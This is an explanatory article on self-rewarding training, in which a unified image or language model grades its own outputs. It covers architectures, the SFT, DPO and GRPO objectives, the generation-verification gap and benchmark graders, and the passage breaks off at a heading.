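# Using a model's own understanding to reward and train what it generates

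## What does it mean for a model to reward itself?

Self-rewarding training uses an AI model's own judgement to improve it. The model produces several outputs for the same request, grades them, and trains on the grades so that outputs like the ones it graded highly become more likely. No person or second model grades the outputs. Researchers have tried this with language models and with models that read and draw images.

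Self-reward is an attempt to use a model's judgment of its own pictures to improve how it draws. Suppose a model is asked for a photo of three carrots above two microwaves, and it draws four carrots and one microwave. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt like this to compare image models. If the same model is then asked whether its picture matches the request, it may well answer, correctly, that it does not. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, in which ChatGPT o3 was given a prompt that depended on an unstated physical principle and identified its own images as incorrect. Such a judgment contains useful information that the model did not use while drawing.

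### One model, two branches

A unified multimodal model can both interpret and generate images. Its understanding branch reads an image and answers in text, and its generation branch produces an image from a text prompt. In some models, the branches are just two ways of using the same network. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general plan as encoders that turn inputs into internal representations, a backbone that combines them, and decoders that turn the result into words or pixels. Three designs of these models are common.

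An autoregressive model handles a picture as if it were text. A tokeniser replaces each patch of the image with an entry from a fixed codebook, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) predicts these image tokens one after another, as it predicts words:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A decoder then turns the finished tokens into pixels.

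A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps. During training it receives an image $x_t$ with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and learns to predict the noise by minimising $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. Pure diffusion designs extend the idea to text. MMaDA and UniDisc, which *Cheers* (2026) gives as examples, restore many masked or corrupted image and text tokens at a time.

Hybrid models write text word by word and make images by diffusion, and they differ most in how much of the model the two processes share. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) separates deep fusion, where one transformer processes both text and image, from shallow fusion, where a vision-language model passes its internal states to a separate diffusion model. *Argus-Unified* (2026) treats shallow fusion as only loosely coupled. Bagel, an open model used in many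 self-reward experiments, falls somewhere between the two. It has two sets of transformer parameters, joined in the attention computation (*Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, 2026). One set (an "expert") handles the tokens of the image Bagel is drawing, and the other handles everything else (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, *Echo-4o*, 2025).

The labels are not much help because researchers apply them differently. Pan and colleagues classify Bagel as a diffusion model and BLIP3-o as a hybrid, while Zhao and colleagues classify Bagel as a hybrid and BLIP3-o as an autoregressive model. For self-reward, the important distinction is which parameters a training step changes. If training the generator changes parameters that the understanding branch also uses, the model can answer the same question about the same picture differently afterwards.

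| Model | What both branches use | What belongs to one branch | Can training the generator change the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | Image tokeniser and transformer | Very little | Yes |
| Janus-Pro | Language model | A separate image encoder for each branch | Yes, through the language model |
| X-Omni | Language model | A diffusion decoder for drawing | Yes, through the language model |
| Bagel | Attention between the two experts | An image encoder and an expert for each branch | Only if training reaches the understanding expert |
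| BLIP3-o | Vision-language model | A diffusion model for drawing | Not while the vision-language model stays frozen |

### The loop

Write $\pi_\theta(x\mid y)$ for the probability that the model draws image $x$ when given prompt $y$. The loop then has four steps.

1. Sample: for each prompt, the model draws $N$ images $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Sampling is random, so the images differ.
2. Score: the same model looks at each image alongside the prompt and produces a score $s_i$.
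3. Convert: the scores become a training signal, for instance a list of accepted images or a set of better-and-worse pairs.
4. Update: training changes $\theta$, and the new model goes back to the first step.

Han and colleagues score each image by asking "Does this image describe $y$?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If none of the $N$ images for a prompt gets a yes, the prompt goes into a discard pool for later. Both methods start from text alone. Han and colleagues use about 6,000 prompts, and Pan and colleagues use 50,000.

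The loop can only help to the extent that the images the judge picks are better than the model's average image, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. If the judge accepted images at random, they would be an ordinary sample of what the model already draws, and training on them would teach it nothing.

### Three ways to train on the scores

Suppose the model draws four pictures of the carrots and microwaves and scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

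Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen examples, here the pictures its own judge accepted. With $D$ as the set of accepted pairs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,x)\in D}\,\log \pi_\theta(x\mid y)$$

Lowering the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss makes the accepted pictures more probable. For a diffusion model, the loss uses the noise-prediction error on those pictures instead of the log-probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the pictures scoring 0.9 and 0.6 would enter the training set $D$ with equal weight, and the other two would be dropped. SFT is simple and fairly stable, but the model doesn't learn from the rejected pictures.

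Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses those failures. It takes a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected picture $x_l$ for the same prompt, here the ones scoring 0.9 and 0.2, and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x_w)-h_\theta(x_l)]\big),\qquad h_\theta(x)=\log\pi_\theta(x\mid y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of picture $x$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from that copy. The loss falls when the preferred picture gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Diffusion models again need a substitute for the probabilities. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal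 Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) measure how much the trained model's noise-prediction error differs from the reference model's, and push that difference down for the preferred picture relative to the rejected one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning that uses every picture in the group. It turns each reward $R_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the others for the same prompt:

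$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

For the four scores above, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.27, which gives advantages of roughly 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. Training raises the probability of the first two pictures and lowers that of the others. In the form that Pan and colleagues use, the model maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(r_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

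where $r_i$ is the probability of picture $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping removes any incentive to push a good picture beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its old probability on the strength of one batch. One consequence of the group comparison is easy to miss. A judge that scores every picture for a prompt 0.1 too high does no harm, because the excess cancels when the mean comes off. A judge that is too generous to one kind of picture does harm. And if all the scores in a group are equal, the group carries no signal at all.

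The last term in the GRPO objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows when the trained model often draws pictures that the original rarely drew. In the simplified case where the model maximises the plain expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, the best possible solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, if one picture scores 0.1 above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A picture that the original model would never draw stays at zero probability whatever its score. The penalty matters more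 with a self-reward than with a trustworthy one, since nobody knows how well the judge does on pictures very unlike those the model started out drawing. DPO gets a similar restraint from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its loss. Plain SFT's only restraint is that its examples came from the model itself.

### Where the scores come from

These three methods can use scores from any source. Training is self-rewarding when the model being trained computes the scores.

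The most direct alternative is to have people compare or rate the outputs. Human feedback is slow and expensive at scale, so developers often train a separate reward model to predict what people would prefer. Wang and colleagues trained one, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 samples of preference data covering images and video. It ranks another model's outputs in pairs, scores them individually, and selects the best and worst for DPO training. The procedure would be nearly the same if a model's own understanding branch replaced UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward is itself a vision-language model, so it differs from self-reward in its extra training on preferences and its separate parameters.

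A program can reward answers that are checkable, by comparing the result of a sum with the known value or running code against tests. Less of a picture can be checked this way. An object detector can count carrots, but somebody has to write the rule, and Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) object in *SRUM* that such rule-based rewards need redesigning for each task. A self-reward can be applied to any prompt the model can read, but the judge and the generator may share misconceptions. A model with a wrong idea of some object can draw it wrongly and then approve the drawing.

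It is not always clear whether a model is rewarding itself. When Jin and colleagues train Bagel, a separate segmentation model proposes the regions of the picture for Bagel to grade. They call this model a localisation aid and point out that Bagel assigns all the scores. That seems fair, though the procedure still depends on an outside tool.

### Which version of the model judges

"The same model" is ambiguous once training has begun, because the initial model and the model at step 5,000 have different parameters.

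A frozen judge keeps its parameters fixed while the generator trains. Jin and colleagues use the understanding module to score all the candidates, and they cache the scores before training the generator. A given picture's reward never changes, which makes the results easier to interpret. But the cached scores cover only pictures from the start of training, so the judge never scores what the generator produces later.

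A judge can also change between rounds, as in an extended version of Han and colleagues' method. At chosen points in training, the updated model generates new pictures for the failed prompts in the discard pool and grades them with its updated understanding branch. Any prompt that now yields an accepted picture joins the training set.

In the GRPO loop of Pan and colleagues, the model under training computes the reward, so the judge can change with every update. *SUDER* (2025) includes both this kind of joint training in a single model and a variant that trains understanding and generation alternately in two models. A changing judge may improve along with the generator, but it also makes the reward curve hard to interpret, because the average reward could rise from better pictures or from a more lenient judge.

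### The image benchmarks and their graders

To tell whether the pictures have improved, researchers need an oracle, a reference that the loop does not use. For images, this is usually a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts with an automatic grader. The graders are also models and make their own mistakes.

GenEval has 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, colour, count, position, and the matching of colours to objects. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, finds the objects. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, identifies their colours, and arithmetic on the detector's bounding boxes gives their positions. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked this grader against more than 23,000 human annotations. The grader agreed with people on 83% of images when GenEval was released, but it has become less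 accurate as image models have changed. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, which is 17.7 points below the 93.1% that people gave. When Bagel wrote out its reasoning before drawing, the grader gave it 78.8% and people gave it 87.7%. So a gain of two or three points on GenEval is weak evidence by itself, because the pictures may only have become easier for an old detector to recognise.

Ye and colleagues built GenEval++ as a harder replacement, with 280 prompts that combine more objects and attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades each picture against a checklist of objects, counts, colours, positions and sizes, and the picture passes only if every item is correct. The test is stricter, and GPT-4.1 is probably a more perceptive grader. But each of the seven categories has only 40 prompts, so with one picture per prompt, each picture accounts for 2.5 points of its category's score.

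T2I-CompBench tests how models combine attributes, objects and relations. Its extended version, T2I-CompBench++, has 2,400 prompts in eight dimensions, according to *UniGenBench++* (2025). The original graders are specialised models for detecting objects and matching images to text. Jin and colleagues report some results from traditional graders of this kind, but rely mainly on Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model from Alibaba. The choice of grader affects the scores a lot. On complex prompts, Bagel scores 83.3 with Qwen and 43.1 with the traditional grader. On spatial relations, Janus-Pro scores 79.7 with Qwen and 20.6 with the traditional one. Han and colleagues use the benchmark's own metrics, so their T2I-CompBench numbers aren't comparable with Jin's main results.

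Jin and colleagues prefer Qwen because the older graders tend to treat a prompt as a bag of words and miss its logic. This is plausible, but Qwen is not fully independent of BLIP3-o, one of the two models they train. According to Zhao and colleagues, BLIP3-o uses Qwen2.5-VL as its backbone, so a grader from the same family may miss the same errors as the judge inside the training loop.

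## Why can a model judge better than it produces?

A model that understands a request for three carrots should seemingly draw three, so it is puzzling that a model can catch its own mistakes. Researchers have offered several explanations. Checking a finished object can take less computation than finding it. A judge answers a narrower question than a generator. Random sampling introduces errors that the model can recognise afterwards. Training may also have taught the model more about recognising things than about producing them. More than one explanation can apply to the same task. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because the right answer to a sum is easier to define than the right picture.

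### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Take a model $\pi$ that responds to prompt $y$ with output $x$, and let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of the output, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The model's average quality is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid y)}\,[u(x,y)]$$

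The judge has no access to $u$. It gives each output a score $s(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the model's outputs produces a new distribution, and the gap is the improvement in average quality:

$$\pi_w(x\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(x\mid y)\,w(s(x,y)),\qquad \text{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi)$$

The gap is measured before any training, so it separates the judge's contribution from the effect of the later training step. The answers are also reweighted separately for each prompt, so the gap doesn't count gains that come only from dropping hard prompts. Suppose a model always gets easy questions right and hard questions wrong. A perfect judge would discard every answer to the hard questions, and the accepted answers would be much more accurate overall than the original set, but the model would not have a better answer to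 any question.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there.

They measured both quantities on base models (those without the later training that turns them into assistants) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi series, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. In the simplest judging method, "multiple choice", the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the chain-of-thought methods, the model writes a short justification before giving a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs until one is left.

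The tasks were GSM8K (1,320 school maths problems), MATH (5,000 harder ones), Natural Questions (3,610 trivia questions) and 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The Qwen-2 models' results depended heavily on the task. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Qwen-2 size | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | GSM8K relative gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
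| 0.5B | 26.19 | 0.64 | 1.58 | 6.51 | −0.06 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 48.82 | 2.78 | 9.96 | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 76.42 | 1.97 | 13.73 | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72B | 81.69 | 2.08 | 14.34 | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

The GSM8K gaps in the table, which come from marks out of ten, are positive but small, and a different judging method can make them negative. Keeping the answers that Qwen-1.5 14B rated highest by multiple choice lowered its accuracy by 5.61 points, while selecting by its written yes-or-no verdicts raised accuracy by 1.79 points. The marks were also lenient, and 10 out of 10 was the most common mark for every model.

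The main result of *Mind the Gap* is that, with a suitable judging method, the relative gap grows with the amount of computation used in pre-training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that amount. The trend is clear in the table, but it isn't perfectly smooth elsewhere. For Qwen-1.5, the relative gap drops from 6.92% at 4 billion parameters to 5.50% at 7 billion, then rises to 14.96% at 72 billion. The absolute gap shows no such trend, and the smallest models gain almost nothing from their own judgments.

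### Checking can be cheaper than finding

Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can instantly check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try.

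Proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes can always turn a judge into a generator. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the gap between judging and generating in such cases is the computation needed for the search. The P versus NP question is whether a clever algorithm can always avoid that search. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The question was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes the two classes differ but does not expect to see a proof.

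Proving whether P equals NP might make little practical difference. If they are equal, the algorithm for solving NP problems could still be too slow to use. If they differ, neural networks could still do well on the problems people care about, as Fortnow notes.

A recent result shows how loosely the theory is tied to practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how hard searching is. It was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c>0$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which eventually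 beats every $2^{cn}$ but still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't settle P versus NP. The algorithm also brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer.

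So complexity theory offers an analogy for self-reward but no guarantee. It describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size, while a model faces particular problems of limited size. For example, Song and colleagues chose four-by-four sudoku because generalised sudoku is, as far as anyone knows, much easier to check than to solve. Yet a short program can solve a four-by-four grid instantly, and most of the language models could neither solve the puzzles nor improve by checking them. Selecting answers using these checks roughly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but made Llama-3 70B slightly worse.

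*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) divides the gap between judging and producing into a task-level part and a model-level part. The task-level part is how much easier checking is than producing for that kind of problem. The model-level part is how much more accurate a particular model is at checking than at producing. Sudoku has a large task-level gap, but a model benefits only if it can carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of maths being checked during pre-training and very little sudoku, though they concede that they reached this explanation after seeing the results.

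There is a cleaner demonstration that the two abilities can come apart. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Each training example paired a real cycle with another ordering of the same points. The model's score for an ordering was based on how far training had raised its probability:

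$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(x\mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)}$$

The trained model scored the real cycle higher in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but it did not generate a correct cycle for any network in the training or test sets.

A model can learn to score answers correctly while remaining unlikely to produce the right ones, even though the score is computed from its generation probabilities. The score depends on a ratio, and a tiny probability can grow several times over and stay tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every right answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if its chance of producing a right answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta=2$, a chance of one in a billion becomes at most 7.4 in a billion. The experiment used labelled pairs. It shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to produce, but leaves open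 whether a model also learns to judge from ordinary training, without such pairs.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general. If a proof is a path of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, the generator has to find the whole path, while the judge only has to check that each step follows. This is an intuition, not a measured result. For images, the computational explanation is more plausible when a prompt imposes many constraints at once. A huge number of different pictures show three carrots above two microwaves, so drawing one requires little search.

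### The judge's question is narrower

"Is Paris the capital of France?" may be an easier question for a model than "What is the capital of France?", even though recalling the answer involves almost no search. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this factual gap from the computational one, and from an aesthetic gap in which a model can recognise good writing that it could not have written. A model verifies a fact by choosing between two words, but to state the fact it has to pick a sequence from its entire vocabulary, and each additional token is another chance to make a mistake.

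When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, since superseded, produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time.

Comparing the average of 84% with 50% would exaggerate the gap, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the more common answer, which leaves GPT 5.4 at 34 points above guessing. The correction matters more when most candidates are wrong. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a judge that always says no is 90% accurate, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

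The trivia results in *Mind the Gap* seem to contradict this. Song and colleagues found gaps below one point or negative in every model they tested, and they argue that a model which has not learned a fact can neither recall nor recognise it. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since their trivia results use only multiple-choice judging, which they found unreliable elsewhere. But the source of the candidate answers matters more. Davidson and colleagues showed the model either the true answer or a wrong one they had made up. In Song and colleagues' test, the model judges answers it has just generated, as it does in a self-reward loop, so the wrong ones are those it already finds plausible. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model can dismiss an absurd capital for France, such as "Banana", far more easily than a plausible one, such as "London". A model that has just answered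 "London" has presumably found it credible. The trivia result is therefore the closer test for self-reward, and it is discouraging for errors that come from missing knowledge.

Even a narrow question can be hard to judge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a software testing case in which language models were better at writing test assertions (statements of what a program should output) than at telling which existing assertions were correct. An assertion is short, and a model can often write one by following a familiar pattern. To judge an existing assertion, the model has to work out what the program should do and then whether the assertion captures it.

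### Sampling makes mistakes the model can notice

A model samples its output at random from a distribution, and some samples are bad. If it gets each step of a solution right with probability 0.95, independently, it completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. When the model judges a solution, it sees all 20 steps and needs to find only one error to reject it. On this account, the model often had the knowledge to avoid its mistake, and another attempt might well have succeeded.

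If so, the gap should shrink when sampling becomes less random. Song and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and found that selection helped less at 0.5 than at their usual 0.7. If the model always picks the most likely token, it gives the same answer every time and the judge has nothing to choose between. The smaller benefit at 0.5 fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a lower temperature removes unusual right answers along with careless wrong ones. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the loss of variety.

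In their cross-verification experiment with Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models, they held the judge fixed and changed the generator. The gap shrank as the generator became more capable, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to detect. It makes fewer careless mistakes, and its remaining errors are closer to real misunderstandings, which a judge that shares them will miss. When they held the generator fixed instead, the gap grew as the judge became more capable.

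Selection that only removes careless mistakes makes the model more consistent at what it could already do, which is the idea behind sharpening. This is worth having, but the loop would run out of useful training data once the model stopped making those mistakes.

### Recognition comes earlier in training

The understanding branch of a unified model may have had more or better training. BLIP3-o, for example, starts from a finished vision-language model and adds a new component for drawing. Testing whether a gap can arise without unequal training requires giving both abilities the same data, as Davidson and colleagues did with invented facts.

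Researchers wrote 150 fictional facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families and had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Training included only these plain sentences. The researchers then asked the models to name the cure, to say whether the right substance was the cure, and to say whether a wrong one was.

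In every model, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could recognise facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with further training, but it persisted in the smallest Phi model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it gave no sign of the gap.

Verification also lasted longer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined slowly and settled at a higher level. So a gap can open even when the data is balanced, because recognition needs less exposure and survives more interference. Extra training for the understanding branch would presumably widen the gap, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

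Durable recognition is a drawback for self-reward, because a model that still recognizes old answers will approve ones that used to be right or are nearly right. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the chart position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

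The researchers also tested models on real facts, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. With very little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more, they could verify but not state them, and with a lot they could do both. Self-reward on factual material could therefore help only in the middle range, where models can verify facts they can't state.

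### What selection does to the odds

How much can a judge of a given quality help? Take one prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's output is right. The judge accepts right outputs at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong outputs at the false-positive rate (FPR). Among all outputs, a share $p\cdot\text{TPR}$ is right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$ is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted set is therefore

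$$p'=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

and dividing the right share by the wrong share gives a simpler rule:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Keeping only the outputs the judge accepts multiplies the odds that an output is right by TPR/FPR. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Out of 100 outputs, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 36 of the 54 accepted outputs are right, or 67%. If training makes the model produce outputs just like the accepted ones, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the odds triple in each further round. Accuracy rises to 86% after the second round and 95% after the third.

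If TPR equals FPR, the odds don't change. A judge that accepts 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones leaves the accepted set still 40% right, and so does one that accepts half of each. A high approval rate is therefore no evidence that a judge is helping, and a strict judge can be very useful. With a TPR of only 0.5 and an FPR of 0.05, the ratio is 10 and one round raises accuracy from 40% to 87%. But this judge accepts only 23% of the outputs, so the model has to generate more of them.

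Under this rule, accepting fewer wrong answers can help much more than accepting more correct ones. Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1.0 improves the ratio by 11%, while halving the FPR from 0.3 to 0.15 doubles it. GPT 5.4's basketball figures correspond to a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.12, a ratio of 6.7, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But that FPR is for altered scores that the researchers supplied, and it is probably higher for the model's own mistakes. More reasoning didn't clearly help. Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning effort made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, which raises both the TPR and the FPR.

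Combining judging methods can lower the FPR if the methods make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, requiring an output to pass both would multiply the two ratios. Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2 1.5B on GSM8K. The gap was 5.27 points with multiple choice alone, 2.78 with marks out of ten alone, and 7.68 when they kept only the answers that passed both.

The odds rule also suggests a more cautious reading of their scaling trend. For a judge with ratio $R$, the relative gap on a prompt is $p(R-1)/(1+p(R-1))$, which rises with $p$ even if $R$ is constant. With $R$ fixed at 1.2, the relative gap would be about 9% for a generator that is 49% accurate and about 14% for one that is 82% accurate. Qwen-2 has roughly those accuracies at 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and its measured gaps are 10% and 14%. Much of the trend could therefore come from better generators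 rather than more discriminating judges. Keeping the ratio constant is still something of an achievement, because the larger model's errors are harder to catch. A ratio of 1.2 is also far below the ratio of 3 in the worked example.

### Why the second round is harder

The increase from 40% to 95% depends on the assumptions that the trained generator reproduces the accepted set and that the judge's error rates stay fixed.

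Song and colleagues express the first as a bound. If training falls short of the accepted set's quality by at most $\varepsilon$, one round improves the model by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. They report that $\varepsilon$ is often small for capable language models. Improvement can also exceed the gap for reasons that have little to do with judgement. After one round on GSM8K, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models they trained improved by more than the gap predicted, because the models had learned the answer format the benchmark expects. A rise in a benchmark score after self-training therefore does not measure the gap.

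The assumption of fixed error rates is harder to defend. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same output, it removes 42 of the 60 wrong outputs in the first round and wrongly accepts the other 18. If the trained generator then reproduces the accepted set faithfully, the judge will accept every output in the second round, so TPR and FPR are both 1 and accuracy stays at 67%. For the odds to triple again, the judge would have to make independent errors each time, or the generator would have to make new kinds of mistakes that the judge can catch.

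Real judges seem closer to the repetitive kind. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each of their own answers 64 times, and the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. When they ran the full loop on GSM8K with models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all sizes. On MATH, this took four rounds. With multiple-choice judging, it took one round.

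The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues tracked pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. It rose over the rounds for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the typical answer improved while some rare right answers disappeared. To find out why, they repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed judge. The loss of variety disappeared when the judge was the answer key, but returned when it was the stronger but fallible Qwen-1.5 72B, because on some questions the generator settled on wrong answers that the judge approved.

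Freezing the judge therefore does not keep its error rates constant, because they also depend on the outputs, which training changes, possibly towards more convincing wrong answers. A loop that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer has the same weakness. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect such a loop to help only as long as the model judges better than it produces at each step. They found that a reward which tracked correctness early in training could later stop doing so (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*).

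## Do image models understand more than they can draw?

Image models mostly do understand more than they can draw, at least among the unified models that researchers have tested. A model can often give the right answer in words but fail to draw it, and the reverse is less common. The most direct way to measure this gap is to ask a model about its own pictures, but this has a serious weakness, because a model that approves everything it draws gets a perfect score.

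### Asking a model about its own pictures

Han and colleagues had six unified models draw pictures for a set of prompts, then asked each model whether its pictures matched the prompts. The non-unification score is the share of pictures that the model's own understanding branch rejects, so it should be near zero if the understanding and generation branches agree. Earlier studies had used outside evaluators such as ChatGPT, whose biases Han and colleagues wanted to avoid.

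The models were Emu3, Show-o, VILA-U, Janus-Pro, Bagel and BLIP3-o. The prompts had three levels of difficulty, with three subtasks each. Easy prompts, from GenEval, name one or two objects, sometimes with colours ("a photo of a red cake and a purple chair"). Medium prompts, from T2I-CompBench++, add textures, spatial relations and longer descriptions. Hard prompts come from Science-T2I, a benchmark in which the right picture depends on a fact the prompt leaves out. For example, a block of ice at 60 °C should be melting, and an iron ball left in oxygen for decades should be rusty.

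The prompts are sorted into levels because difficulty affects both branches. Nearly any model can draw a cat and recognise one, so a test full of cats would make nearly every model look consistent. With a mirror reflection, the generator may get the physics wrong and the judge may fail to recognise a correct reflection. Sorting the prompts keeps the result from depending on the mix of easy and hard ones, but it doesn't separate bad drawing from bad judging within a level.

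Rejections generally rose with difficulty, and VILA-U had the highest score, 58.47%. That matches 69 rejections out of the 118 physics prompts, so the headline figure probably comes from a single subtask. Show-o and Emu3 rejected few of their pictures, while the stronger models Bagel and BLIP3-o rejected more.

Janus-Pro goes against the trend. It rejected 43% of its pictures for texture prompts such as "fluffy clouds and a glass table", but only 2% to 5% for the science prompts. Its understanding branch probably fails to detect when the science is wrong, since Janus-Pro is unlikely to draw melting ice so much better than clouds.

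### Are the rejections correct?

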